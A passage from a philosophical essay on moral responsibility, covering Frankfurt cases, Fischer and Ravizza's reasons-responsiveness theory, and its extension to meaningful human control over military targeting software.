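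Pereboom answers the dilemma with a case in which the sign appears only if the agent is moving towards the alternative. Joe is considering whether to claim an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a moral reason struck him with a certain force. It is not determined whether one will, and he might still cheat if one did. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make him decide to cheat if it detected a moral reason striking him with that force. No reason does, and he cheats on his own.

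The device only has to watch for a moral reason occurring to Joe, which must happen before any honest choice, so it does not need to predict what he will choose. Such a reason could occur to him at any moment up to the decision, so its absence so far does not determine that he will cheat. Joe did have an alternative, since a moral reason could have occurred to him. But he would then have thought about morality only for a moment before the device took over, which hardly amounts to refusing to cheat, and his responsibility does not seem to rest on that alternative. A defender of PAP might still say that Joe should have thought more about what was right, and that we blame him for cheating only because he could have done so. This reply works only if Joe had control over whether moral reasons occurred to him, and the case can be described so that he had no such control.

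### Walls in the brain

David Hunt tried to remove the flicker altogether by removing the intervener. In his example, every neural pathway that would have led Jones to a different decision is blocked, but by coincidence his deliberation follows the only open one, so the blocks never affect it. The example needs no sign of what Jones will decide and no one ready to step in. Alfred Mele and David Robb offered a related case, in which Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will cause a certain decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes that decision then on his own, which he does.

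Levy thinks blockage fails, and explains why with a brick wall that fits closely around a walker and happens to move exactly as he does. If the walker could push against the wall and it would then carry him along, the wall plays the same role as Black, and the walker still has a flicker of an alternative, which is to go unwillingly. To remove the flicker, we have to suppose that he cannot even try to push. But Levy argues that a wall that prevents him from trying forces him to go where he goes. He may have his own reason for going, but the wall has also forced him to have that reason.

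Defenders of blockage will not accept this last step. They agree that the wall rules out every other reason but deny that it produced the one he has, and Frankfurt's original point was that making something unavoidable is different from bringing it about. Levy's argument works best against the coincidence. If nothing determined which way the deliberation would go, it might have gone towards a wall, which would have stopped or diverted it as Black would have. If it could not have gone that way, the obvious explanation is that the wall kept it on course. Hunt must therefore say that the deliberation was undetermined and yet could not have gone anywhere else, in which case "undetermined" means very little.

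Levy does not conclude that determinism rules out responsibility. In a deterministic world, it may still be true that someone would have acted differently if they had tried harder, and would have tried harder if they had wanted to. In blockage cases, the walls make such statements false. Determinism may therefore leave people a kind of alternative that blockage does not.

### Fischer's deterministic version

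Fischer has also tried a version that assumes determinism. In it, Jones involuntarily raises his left eyebrow at T1 if he is going to choose the Democrat at T2, and his right if he is going to choose the Republican. Because determinism holds, the sign is always accurate. Black sees the left eyebrow go up and does not intervene. If the right had gone up, the chip would have made Jones choose the Democrat anyway.

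Fischer claims that determinism and Black together leave Jones unable to choose otherwise, and that Black's presence is irrelevant to Jones's responsibility. He takes no position on whether determinism alone removes alternatives. He concludes that if Jones is not responsible, it is not because he lacked an alternative. He does not ask us to agree that Jones is responsible, since that would beg the question. He then argues that determinism does not threaten responsibility in any other way.

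Cohen, in *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*, objects that this confuses what guarantees a fact with what explains it. Suppose that determinism does remove all alternatives, and that Black is replaced in the story by a woman named Lisa, who is giving a lecture on the other side of town. Determinism and Lisa's lecture together guarantee that Jones cannot choose otherwise, and the lecture is irrelevant to his responsibility. Nobody would conclude that his lack of alternatives is irrelevant too. The lecture does not help to explain why he lacks them, because determinism alone explains that.

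To avoid this, Fischer needs Black's presence to help explain why Jones cannot choose otherwise. Cohen argues that if determinism alone removes alternatives, Black explains this no more than Lisa does. Black is part of the explanation only if determinism alone leaves some alternatives open. But Fischer has taken no position on that, and he cannot assume it when arguing with someone who believes the opposite.

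Fischer had asked why one explanation should exclude another, and Cohen agrees that it need not. If Jones's own beliefs and desires were enough to cause his choice, and an electromagnetic field was also enough, each would fully explain why he could not choose otherwise. But Black is not like the field, because without determinism the sign he uses is unreliable and he cannot control the choice, as Fischer had conceded to Stewart Goetz. Cohen's objection defends only people who accept PAP and think that determinism removes alternatives. He grants that Fischer's argument may succeed against those who accept PAP but think that determinism leaves alternatives in place.

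### Could Jones have chosen otherwise after all?

Kadri Vihvelin argues that the stories blur two kinds of intervener. One waits until Jones begins to choose or act differently and then stops him, so Jones can at least begin to choose otherwise. The other would act earlier, on some sign of what Jones is going to do, and prevent him from ever beginning. But this second intervener never actually does anything to Jones, and Vihvelin denies that Jones loses an ability merely because someone *would* have interfered with it. On her view, the stories seem to remove every alternative only because readers shift from one kind of intervener to the other.

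Vihvelin's point about ability belongs to a wider defence of PAP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Wilderness Tim, who knows how to drive but is stranded miles from any car. He has the general ability to drive but lacks the ability that depends on his circumstances. Jones, whose brain Black has left alone, likewise keeps the general ability to vote either way. If PAP requires only that, Frankfurt cases do not refute it. But if someone blamed Tim for not driving to get help, he would cite the ability he lacks. PAP has traditionally concerned that kind of ability, and Jones appears to lack it too. Cohen suggests that this is because the nearest situation in which Jones votes the other way is one in which Black is absent or his device is broken, and that situation may be too remote to count as open to Jones. Vihvelin and her allies dispute this.

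Fischer concedes that no one has produced a Frankfurt case in which the agent is uncontroversially responsible and has no alternative at all. He calls the debate a "dialectical stalemate" because the more firmly a story closes off Jones's alternatives, the closer it comes to assuming determinism, and the less willing Fischer's opponents are to grant that Jones is responsible. He does not think this saves PAP. If Jones is responsible when his only alternative is an involuntary movement of the eyebrow, it is reasonable to think he would be responsible without it. Fischer thinks PAP looks so plausible because people who act freely are usually also free to do otherwise, which makes it easy to mistake one freedom for the other. He claims only that his view has "a fighting chance".

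### Why the person acted

Someone judging a particular act can leave much of this unsettled, because both sides agree that it matters why the agent acted. Cohen, who defends PAP, accepts that a fact has no bearing on responsibility for an act if it plays no part in the act's causal explanation. Levy thinks that alternatives matter because a person without any must have been forced. Stump, who rejects PAP, agrees with the flicker's defenders that it makes a great difference whether Jones decided on his own or a device produced the decision. She thinks that responsibility requires people to be the ultimate source of what they do and that determinism would prevent this, so someone can reject PAP and still hold that determinism rules out responsibility.

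All of them could therefore begin an inquiry into Jones's act by asking what moved him. If it was only terror, as with Jones₂, he has an excuse whichever side is right about PAP. If he acted for his own reasons and could have refused, the threat does not excuse him. They disagree about the case where he acted for his own reasons and truly had no alternative. Even there, defenders of the flicker will usually agree with Frankfurt that Jones is to blame, but for a different reason.

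A man who acts for his own reasons may still not be responsible for what he does. Jones₁ acted for his own reasons, and Frankfurt held only that the threat took away none of the responsibility he would otherwise have had. But once Jones₁ had decided, no penalty could have changed what he did. Someone so unresponsive to reasons may lack the control over his acts that responsibility requires.

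## The view that responsibility requires responsiveness to reasons

Once Jones₁ had decided, no penalty could change his mind. He acted for his own reasons, but he still seems to lack some control over what he does. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential account of that control in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They argued that responsibility depends on the process that leads a person to act. That process must be the person's own and sensitive enough to reasons, but the person need not have been able to do anything else.

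Fischer has a further motive for holding that responsibility does not require alternatives. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, imagines physicists finding that the laws of nature fix what happens next with a probability of 99 per cent, or of 100 per cent. He thinks that neither result should make us stop holding one another responsible, because our standing as responsible agents should not "hang on a thread". If PAP is true, and if laws that fix the future with certainty leave nobody an alternative, our standing would depend on which result the physicists found. Fischer admits that this makes his theory attractive but does not show that it is true.

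### Steering a car that can turn only one way

Fischer imagines steering a working car to the right when he could have steered it to the left. He uses "guidance control" for the control he exercises in actually steering the car, and "regulative control" for the power to do something else. Now suppose that, unknown to him, the steering is faulty, so that the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn left. He turns right as before, and the fault has no effect. He has guidance control without regulative control. If a sneeze or a seizure had swung the wheel, he would have had neither. In the faulty car he could still have decided to turn left, as Sally could in the driving lesson, so Fischer relies on Frankfurt's Black to remove that alternative too.

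On Fischer and Ravizza's definition, a person has guidance control of an act if and only if the act comes from the person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. By "mechanism" Fischer means roughly the way the act came about, such as deliberation, habit or compulsion. Guidance control covers only the part of responsibility that concerns freedom, and a separate condition covers knowledge.

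To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we hold it fixed and vary the reasons. Take Jones, who votes for Obama while Black's chip sits idle in his brain. If we included the chip in the test, Jones would vote for Obama whatever he learned about the candidate, and would seem as unresponsive as a sleepwalker. Fischer and Ravizza exclude the chip because a vote it caused would come from a different mechanism than Jones's actual vote did. Ordinary reasoning produced the actual vote, and someone reasoning in that way would have voted differently given a good enough reason.

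Fischer uses imagined scenarios to find out what the actual mechanism is like, without claiming that Jones himself could have entered them and voted differently. In the same way, salt in a sealed jar is soluble because it would dissolve in water, even though no water can reach it.

It is harder to tell idle obstacles from real ones when someone fails to act. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, defends two judgements from the book. In the first case, John sees a child struggling in the sea, believes he could easily save it, and walks on because he can't be bothered. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him on the way. Fischer and Ravizza hold that John is not responsible for failing to save the child, although we can still blame him for not trying. In the second case, a man keeps the sharks in a pen and would release them only if John jumped in. Here they hold John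 responsible for not saving the child.

Fischer and Ravizza defend the difference by comparison with a Frankfurt case. Suppose a backup would have given John an irresistible urge to walk on if he had been about to help. They would disregard that urge because it never arose, and they think consistency requires them to disregard sharks that never left their pen. Carl Ginet, who accepts PAP, sees no difference between the two beaches, since John could not have saved the child from either. Fischer and Ravizza call such cases puzzling. Their judgement depends on treating an obstacle that is already there differently from one that would appear only if John tried to help.

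### How much responsiveness?

The most demanding standard, strong responsiveness, requires that if there were sufficient reason to do otherwise, a person acting from the same mechanism would recognise it, choose accordingly and act on the choice. Suppose Ann buys a $50 concert ticket, knowing that she has sufficient reason to keep the money for an overdue electricity bill. She fails this standard, yet she is surely responsible, because we ordinarily blame people for weakness of will.

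Weak responsiveness requires only one possible scenario in which the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise and, acting from the same mechanism, does otherwise for that reason. Ann meets this condition because she would not have paid $5 million. Fischer and Ravizza present this as a first approximation in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) uses ticket prices to show why it is too lenient. Suppose Ann would recognise $5 million as too much but would see nothing wrong with paying $6 million. If she could not explain this sensibly, we would doubt that she understood prices at all, and we should not hold her responsible for buying the ticket.

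Moderate responsiveness lies between the two and sets separate standards for receptivity, which is recognising reasons, and reactivity, which is choosing and acting on them. Receptivity must be regular, meaning that the person, acting from the same mechanism, would recognise sufficient reasons to do otherwise in a range of scenarios, and that these reasons form an understandable pattern. Fischer and Ravizza suggest imagining an interview afterwards in which the person explains the pattern. Some of the reasons must be moral. Reactivity need only be weak, so one scenario in which the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it is enough. Ann is moderately responsive if she would recognise any price above $50 as too high and would see that she should not buy a ticket stolen from a friend, even if only an enormous price would stop her.

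Fischer and Ravizza require more of receptivity because one correct answer does not show understanding. Ann might be right about $5 million by luck. But they hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. If Ann would give up the ticket to save $5 million, then recognising a reason can move her, and when she ignores the electricity bill, the failure is hers. Derk Pereboom, Michael McKenna and Gary Watson have all criticised the claim that reactivity is all of a piece. I also find it doubtful, since a mechanism that can react to a very strong reason may be unable to react to a weaker one.

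Todd and Tognazzini find a gap in Fischer and Ravizza's account of receptivity to reasons. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse his friends. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot recognise yours. His receptivity still counts as regular, since nobody's is perfect, and he would sometimes refrain from slapping other people because it would hurt them. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, he therefore has guidance control when he slaps you, although he could not have seen the reason against it. If they replied that Tony's pattern of receptivity is too odd to count as understandable, they would also have to excuse him for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason.

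One repair is to say that receptivity also cannot be partial, so that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise them all, but it seems possible to be blind to some reasons and not others. A milder version says that someone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. This rules out Tony as described, but not a man who cannot recognise anyone's pain as a reason and is otherwise normal. Todd and Tognazzini prefer to add a requirement that the person, acting from that mechanism, be able to recognise the reason that was actually present. Tony then has an excuse for slapping you but not for slapping Jessica. The requirement concerns the capacity to see that a fact counts as a reason. Someone who could not have known the fact has a different excuse, which Fischer and Ravizza leave to their condition on knowledge.

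### The agoraphobic and the fire

Alfred Mele attacked weak reactivity with the example of a man whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years. His family has pleaded with him and offered him many incentives, and he has just missed his daughter's wedding. But he fears fire even more than going out. If his house had been burning that day, he would have left and gone to the wedding. That one scenario is enough for weak reactivity, so on Fischer and Ravizza's theory he is responsible for staying at home. Mele thinks he is not responsible, because only a raging fire could have made him leave.

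Sympathetic readers have expected the theory to excuse such people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), who adapted guidance control to weapon systems in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, illustrate a lack of responsiveness with an agoraphobic who does not go out into the street to rescue someone. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, excuse people whose urges are literally irresistible, but hold that Mele's man is different because a drastic incentive could have overcome his strong fear. They call him responsible but would not blame him. On their view, being responsible for an act means only being open to praise or blame for it. They add that his need for such a drastic incentive could help a later theory determine how much blame, if any, someone deserves.

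This reply saves the definition by reducing what it settles. We usually ask whether people are responsible because we want to know whether to blame them, and weak reactivity doesn't answer that question for anyone who would respond to some extreme reason.

Fischer later said that he could accept a stricter test. He suggested "spheres of responsiveness", in which the outermost spheres, such as reacting only to a raging fire, would not be enough, though he conceded that the exact borders might be hard to identify. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* proposes a much stronger standard, called regular reasons-responsiveness. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, extend the theory so that people can be more or less responsible, as we ordinarily suppose they are. Degrees fit the agoraphobic's case better than a threshold does, because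 he can barely do what others do easily.

### Making a mechanism one's own

A mechanism can respond well to reasons and still not belong to the person. Fischer and Ravizza describe Mary, who has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. Without her knowledge, a surgeon alters her preferences so that she firmly opposes that right. Her new outlook responds to reasons, and she would change her mind if she saw good grounds to. They hold that she is not responsible for what she does from this outlook, at least at first, because the mechanism is not yet hers.

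People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually in the course of growing up. Fischer and Ravizza set three conditions:

1. The person sees that their choices and actions have effects in the world.
2. The person accepts that others may fairly respond to these choices and actions with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude.
3. The person holds both views because the evidence supports them.

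Ownership in this sense does not require knowing how the mechanism works inside or where all its inputs came from. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin. That person knows the method is random and cannot blame the coin for the result.

Michael Bratman doubts that history matters in this way. If the surgeon leaves Mary with coherent values that respond strongly to reasons, perhaps the surgeon has wronged her and also produced a responsible agent. Bratman also discusses Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists implant a strong but resistible desire for violence. She gives in and hits a friend, and Bratman thinks she is to blame. Fischer and Ravizza find this too severe, and say she would become responsible only by later taking responsibility for her new mechanism. Yet they hold Mele's agoraphobic responsible, and he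 could have gone out just as Judith could have resisted. They explain the difference by the ordinary way his phobia developed, and concede that the distinction is subtle.

Ownership also gives Fischer a partial reply to Pereboom, who argues that there is no relevant difference between Plum, a man whom others manipulate into an act, and a person whose act is determined by past causes. Fischer answers that Plum is not responsible when the manipulation is direct, because the mechanism is not his own, but can be responsible when someone merely designed the start of his life to lead to the act. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom grants that he had neglected the ownership condition.

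The view is weakest where it makes responsibility depend on what people believe about themselves. Mele imagines Phil, who after long reflection becomes convinced that nobody is ever morally responsible. Phil still cares about other people's welfare and acts accordingly, but he does not think he is a fair target of resentment, so on this view he fails the second condition and is not responsible for anything he does. Fischer and Ravizza first accepted this result. They compared Phil to an addict who gives in because he thinks resistance is futile and to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken, and said that all three lack a kind of engagement with their own behaviour.

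But Phil's choices affect the world, and he knows it. A philosopher who cheats a friend should not escape blame because arguments against free will have persuaded him. Fischer later acknowledged that the addict and the sailor fail the first condition, since they do not think their choices make a difference, whereas Phil fails only the second. Fischer was willing to drop the second condition, which would make Phil responsible. "Taking responsibility" would then be a technical term for seeing, on good evidence, that one's choices affect the world, and would lose its ordinary meaning.

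### Which mechanism was it?

Suppose a dispatcher at a haulage firm reads a warning of black ice, sends a driver out anyway, and the lorry crashes. Fischer and Ravizza would ask how she reached the decision, and whether someone deciding in that way would recognise the danger as a reason to keep the lorry in and could act on at least some reason to do so. They would also ask whether she had taken responsibility for deciding in that way.

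She was at the end of her second shift in a row. If the mechanism was her ordinary deliberation, it responds to reasons, because on most nights she would have paid attention to the warning. If it was deliberation by someone too tired to take in what she was reading, it may hardly respond to them at all. Both descriptions are accurate, and they can lead to opposite verdicts about her responsibility.

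When Bratman pressed Fischer and Ravizza on how to tell one mechanism from another, they replied that they had no well worked-out theory. They rely on distinctions that seem natural, try to apply them consistently and ask readers to check whether they have succeeded. They find it tolerably clear that ordinary reasoning differs in kind from reasoning whose inputs someone has implanted. This approach is enough to separate Jones's deliberation from the intervention of Black's chip, which nobody would call deliberation. It doesn't help much with fatigue or with Mele's agoraphobic. He may be panicking when he runs from a fire, and if panic is a different mechanism, his flight doesn't show what his usual mechanism can do.

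Ginet proposed dropping mechanisms and asking whether the *agent* was responsive to reasons at the time. McKenna has also defended an agent-based theory, starting from the thought that people, not processes inside them, respond to reasons. The difficulty is that Jones, with Black standing by, would have voted for Obama whatever reasons he had. Ginet answers that Black's intervention would have changed Jones, so we should consider Jones with the dispositions he had before any interference. With those dispositions, he would have recognised good reasons to vote differently and acted on them.

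On an agent-based theory, we ask whether the dispatcher herself, as she was that night, would have recognised and acted on a suitable range of reasons to keep the lorry in. Fischer found the proposal attractive but suspected that the old problem would return, because we would still have to say what belongs to the agent as she actually was. The dispatcher's fatigue, for example, was part of her condition that night, but so was her knowledge of icy roads, and we have to decide how much of each to hold fixed. The agent-based test does at least make clear that we are examining the agent, and it fits ordinary speech, since we blame the dispatcher rather than her deliberation.

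Carolina Sartorio tries to explain sensitivity to reasons without imagined scenarios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the theory in her 2016 book, *Causation and Free Will*, among those that deny any connection between responsibility and the freedom to do otherwise. She argues that whether someone acts freely depends only on the actual causes of the act, and she counts absences as causes. Suppose one dispatcher sends the lorry partly because no one has reported that the bridge is closed, and a second would have sent it even with such a report. The missing report is among the causes of the first dispatcher's decision but not the second's. Sartorio can therefore find sensitivity to reasons in the actual causes, and would ask which reasons, and which absences of reasons, led to the order.

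Many philosophers doubt that an absence can cause anything. Even if it can, the natural way to find out whether the missing report was a cause is to ask what the dispatcher would have done if it had arrived. Sartorio may be right that responsibility depends only on the actual causes, but an investigator would probably still have to ask the questions that Fischer and Ravizza ask.

### A fair chance to do right

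Now suppose the dispatcher was rested and alert, but her manager had threatened to sack anyone who kept a lorry in that night. Fischer and Ravizza list coercive threats among the things that excuse people, alongside potent drugs and brain lesions. The comparison is awkward because a person with a brain lesion may not respond to reasons, but a person who gives in to a serious threat usually responds to them very well, as Keyne did when he gave the mugger his wallet.

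David Brink and Dana Nelkin classify this excuse differently. In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013), they argue that blame is appropriate only if the person had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. Fair opportunity consists of competence, which includes the capacities to recognise reasons and to act on them, and situational control, which a fully competent person can lose through duress or other features of the circumstances. Criminal law similarly treats insanity as an excuse that concerns the person and duress as one that concerns the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a requirement that the accused had a "reasonable opportunity to avoid" the conduct.

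Brink and Nelkin would therefore ask separately whether the dispatcher was able to see the danger and act on it, and whether the manager's threat left her a fair chance to do so. Losing a job is serious, but a driver's life is worth more, so the threat might reduce her blame without removing it. Fischer and Ravizza could reach much the same result by calling her responsible and then considering how far to blame her. Brink and Nelkin's theory has the advantage of specifying what to look for at that second stage. However, the word "fair" leaves room for disagreement about how much pressure a person should withstand, and a defender of PAP could object that an opportunity to avoid wrongdoing is itself an alternative.

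Nelkin and Susan Wolf hold that people are responsible when they can do the right thing for the right reasons. On this view, someone who acted wrongly is blameworthy only if they could have acted differently. Someone who did the right thing for the right reasons has already shown the ability that responsibility requires, so they can deserve praise even if they had no alternative.

Wolf asks us to imagine two equally good swimmers on two beaches. Each sees a child in trouble, thinks that the child needs help and swims out at once. One could have done otherwise, but the other understood the child's need so clearly that she could not have left. Wolf sees no reason to praise the second swimmer less. But if the swimmers had walked away, it would matter a great deal to Wolf whether each had been able to help.

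Frankfurt would cite Jones to reject the half of this view that concerns blame. Nelkin can reply, much as Vihvelin does, that Jones keeps the relevant ability because nothing actually interferes with his capacities, but her reply faces the same doubt as Vihvelin's. Fischer and Ravizza, like Frankfurt, treat praise and blame alike.

If determinism removes every alternative, the asymmetry also oddly implies that people deserve praise for their good acts but nobody deserves blame for anything. Nelkin avoids this implication by denying that determinism takes away the ability she has in mind.

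Wolf and Nelkin would ask whether a dispatcher who sent the lorry out was able to keep it in for the driver's sake. If she had kept it in because she could not bring herself to risk his life, they would not need to ask whether she could have sent it out.

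## The view that control belongs to the whole targeting system

Fischer and Ravizza looked for responsiveness in the process that leads one person to act. When the commander approves A, software has already carried out much of that process, including all of the narrowing from forty strikes to three. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who built on guidance control, proposed counting the software as part of the mechanism. They drew on philosophers of mind who think that a person's thinking can extend into their tools, as when a forgetful man relies on a notebook.

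Opponents of autonomous weapons had demanded "meaningful human control", meaning that humans, not computers, should control decisions about lethal force and remain morally responsible for them. The phrase won wide support, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it required. A person's presence was not enough, since that person might only press a button by reflex when a light came on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore proposed two necessary conditions. Tracking requires the human-machine system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. Tracing requires some human to understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for its effects.

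### Tracking

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On his view, someone who knows a thing would not believe it if it were false, and would still believe it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the point with a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong property.

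A good record therefore doesn't prove that a system tracks what it should. We have to ask what it would have done if the facts had been different. Targeting software should report children at a target if, and only if, they are there, and their presence should change the plan. In the commander's case, we could ask whether the software would still have listed A if that strike had threatened a hundred civilians. If it would have listed A whatever the death toll, it does not track civilian deaths as a reason against a strike, even when A happens to be the best strike.

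On this view, it matters why D was missing. If the data were bad, the software failed to track a fact. If a ranking rule gave speed more weight than civilian lives, the ranking reflected somebody's priorities, though perhaps not the commander's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a system always to track its operator's reasons. The relevant reasons may be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers, and people who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about whose reasons count. They also say that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when it is used for bad aims. If, to gain an advantage, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, they consider the weapon to be under meaningful human control and the commander culpable.

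### Good reasons and the commander's own reasons

That last case reveals an ambiguity, since the weapon tracks what the commander wants but not what the commander ought to care about. Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes motivating reasons, for which a person acts, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it won't rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one.

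Writers on meaningful human control had mostly described tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this departs from the theories of responsibility the account draws on, such as Fischer and Ravizza's. An addict who acts on her desire for the drug is responding to her motivating reasons, but these theories excuse her because she cannot act on her normative reasons, the good reasons she has to stop. If meaningful human control rests on such theories, the system must track normative reasons.

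Suppose the software learned from the commander's past approvals and left out D because this commander had never paid attention to civilian deaths. The omission would not change the choice, since the commander would have passed over D anyway. But D's lower death toll counts in its favour whether or not the commander cares, so on Veluwenkamp's reading the software fails to track this reason. Fitting the list more closely to the commander's preferences would not correct that failure.

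Kozlovski doubts that systems should always disregard people's bad reasons. It seems sensible for a self-driving car to refuse when its owner wants to run over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. It is less clear that the car should refuse to take someone to the casino because he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. Targeting software that hides every strike it rates as inferior refuses commanders in a similar way, without telling them. There is a case for hiding unlawful strikes, but a much weaker one for hiding strikes that are merely second best.

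A system can also respond well to some good reasons and badly to others. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour, so that a driver's wish to turn right is nearer than her plan to get home safely. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track near reasons perfectly and fail to track distant ones. The software tracks the near reason of stopping the column by dusk, but by omitting D it fails to track the more distant reason of sparing civilians wherever possible.

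### When reasons leave several strikes open

Even a system that tracked every normative reason would face choices that reasons do not settle. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. He starts from Joseph Raz's claim that people usually have several options that they could reasonably either choose or pass over. Someone deciding between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but Raz thought nobody could seriously suggest that the two had exactly the same value.

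Two of the forty strikes might be related in this way. Suppose that E would kill three civilians and destroy the only bridge to a hospital, while F would kill five and leave the bridge standing. Deaths and a lost bridge are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. We can still compare some cases, because a strike that killed fifty people to save the bridge would plainly be worse than E. But a careful commander might judge that neither E nor F is better. They are not equal either. If they were, any small improvement to F would make it the better strike, and it is far from clear that killing four people instead of five would do so. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", a fourth relation in addition to better, worse and equal.

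Software that ranks all forty strikes must assign a number to the loss of the bridge. F ranks above E if the designer counts that loss as equal to three deaths, and below E if the designer counts it as one. Either number might push one of the strikes off the screen, and the ranking would then have settled something that the reasons left open. Kozlovski discusses systems that select or recommend an option, but the same argument applies to systems that drop some. He finds it absurd to think that an officer facing a mutiny could calculate the ideal response by assigning precise weights to justice, deterrence and reconciliation.

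Losing E matters in a different way from losing D. The reasons favoured D over A, so the software failed to track them when it dropped D, and more civilians died. If it drops E and the commander orders F, the commander has still made a reasonable choice, but has lost the chance to decide between the two. Chang holds that people can commit themselves to one of several options that are on a par, and so give themselves a reason to choose it. She thinks such commitments help make people who they are. If she is right, the designer's number takes a chance to make such a commitment from every commander who uses the software. Other philosophers think that these comparisons are merely vague, and that we may settle them by arbitrarily adopting a more precise standard. On their view, it matters less who picks the number, as long as it is reasonable.

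One proposal is that software should make no recommendation in such cases, but Kozlovski points out that this could make it much less useful if such cases are common. A short list has an advantage over a single candidate, because showing the commander both E and F would leave the decision to a person.

### Two kinds of tracing

To satisfy the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and likely effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without any bad intentions. The programmers know the software's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the software because they lack training. This leaves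 a gap because nobody both understands the software and accepts responsibility for its use. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) turns the condition into practical demands, such as keeping logs of actions, defining roles clearly and ensuring that staff understand the technology.

In the literature on responsibility, "tracing" usually means basing blame for a later act on the person's own earlier free choice, as with Tom's drunken punch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven model their condition on this idea, but it requires a person who understands the system, and that person need not have done anything wrong. An engineer who understands the ranking rule can satisfy it for a strike she never hears about. A commander who never bothered to learn how the software makes its list does not satisfy it, and may be to blame for that reason.

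The earlier-choice idea applies to the commander's decision to rely on the tool. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand, or have others check, that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked but didn't, and is later "locked-in" to a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missed check. The commander has a similar duty to find out what the software ranks strikes by and whether it can show the options it leaves out. The dusk deadline prevented another search that day, but it doesn't explain why the commander hadn't asked a month earlier.

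But a pilot cannot repeat the work of every engineer and inspector. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that when the operator is not at fault, responsibility may trace to people further back. They also say that designers must not make such checks unduly difficult. If the commander did ask, and trials had shown that the list nearly always included the least deadly strike, then relying on it would have been reasonable, and there would be no earlier fault to blame the commander for. Even when there is such a fault, it explains only why the commander is to blame for not having D. Blame for choosing A over C does not depend on it.

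Responsibility can also trace to someone else. In a story by Bernard Williams, a captain invites Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and will have them all shot if Jim refuses. Frances Kamm argues that responsibility traces back to the captain, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the "choice architect". The designers of targeting software also decide what choices other people will have. But the captain made Jim's options terrible on purpose, whereas a designer who capped a commander's list of options at three may have had no particular strike in mind. The comparison gives us a reason to hold designers responsible for the limits of the list, but a weaker reason to excuse a commander who chose badly within them.

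*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes meaningful human control as an operator's direct oversight of a system. It proposes the term "command" instead, because a chain of decisions leads up to the use of any such system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control already covers much of that chain, because the person who satisfies the tracing condition does not have to be the operator.

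### A careful system and a careless commander

In one hypothetical case, software tracks every relevant reason. It always puts the least harmful adequate strike at the top of the list, and would change the order if one more civilian were at risk. The commander approves the top entry without reading it, and would have approved anything that appeared there. The strikes vary with the moral reasons, but the commander responds to none of them. If the software counts as part of the commander's own mechanism, the commander seems to acquire guidance control from work the software did.

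*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* accepts that this worry applies to any account that bases responsibility on tracking alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that their account also requires a suitably placed human.

Veluwenkamp gives a further reason for not relying on tracking. Some reasons belong to particular people, such as a daughter's reason to visit her mother. Others are agent-neutral, meaning they are reasons for everyone. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If the likely death of civilians is a reason of this kind, it is the designer's reason as much as the commander's, so we cannot work out which of them is responsible from the fact that the software tracks it. Defenders of the theory could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then contradict many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which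 do belong to particular people, but they would then lose the support of theories of responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracking to determine how the system should behave and tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

This protects the theory from the objection but does not answer our question about the commander. Tracing requires only one suitably placed person, who could be an engineer or the officer who approved the software for use. The system could therefore be under meaningful human control even if the commander understood nothing about it. The careless commander could also be that person, since someone can know exactly what the software does, accept that others will hold them accountable, and still not read the screen. We could then blame the commander for the strike, but we would learn little from it about how they weigh the mission against civilian lives, except that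 they were willing to leave that judgement to the software.

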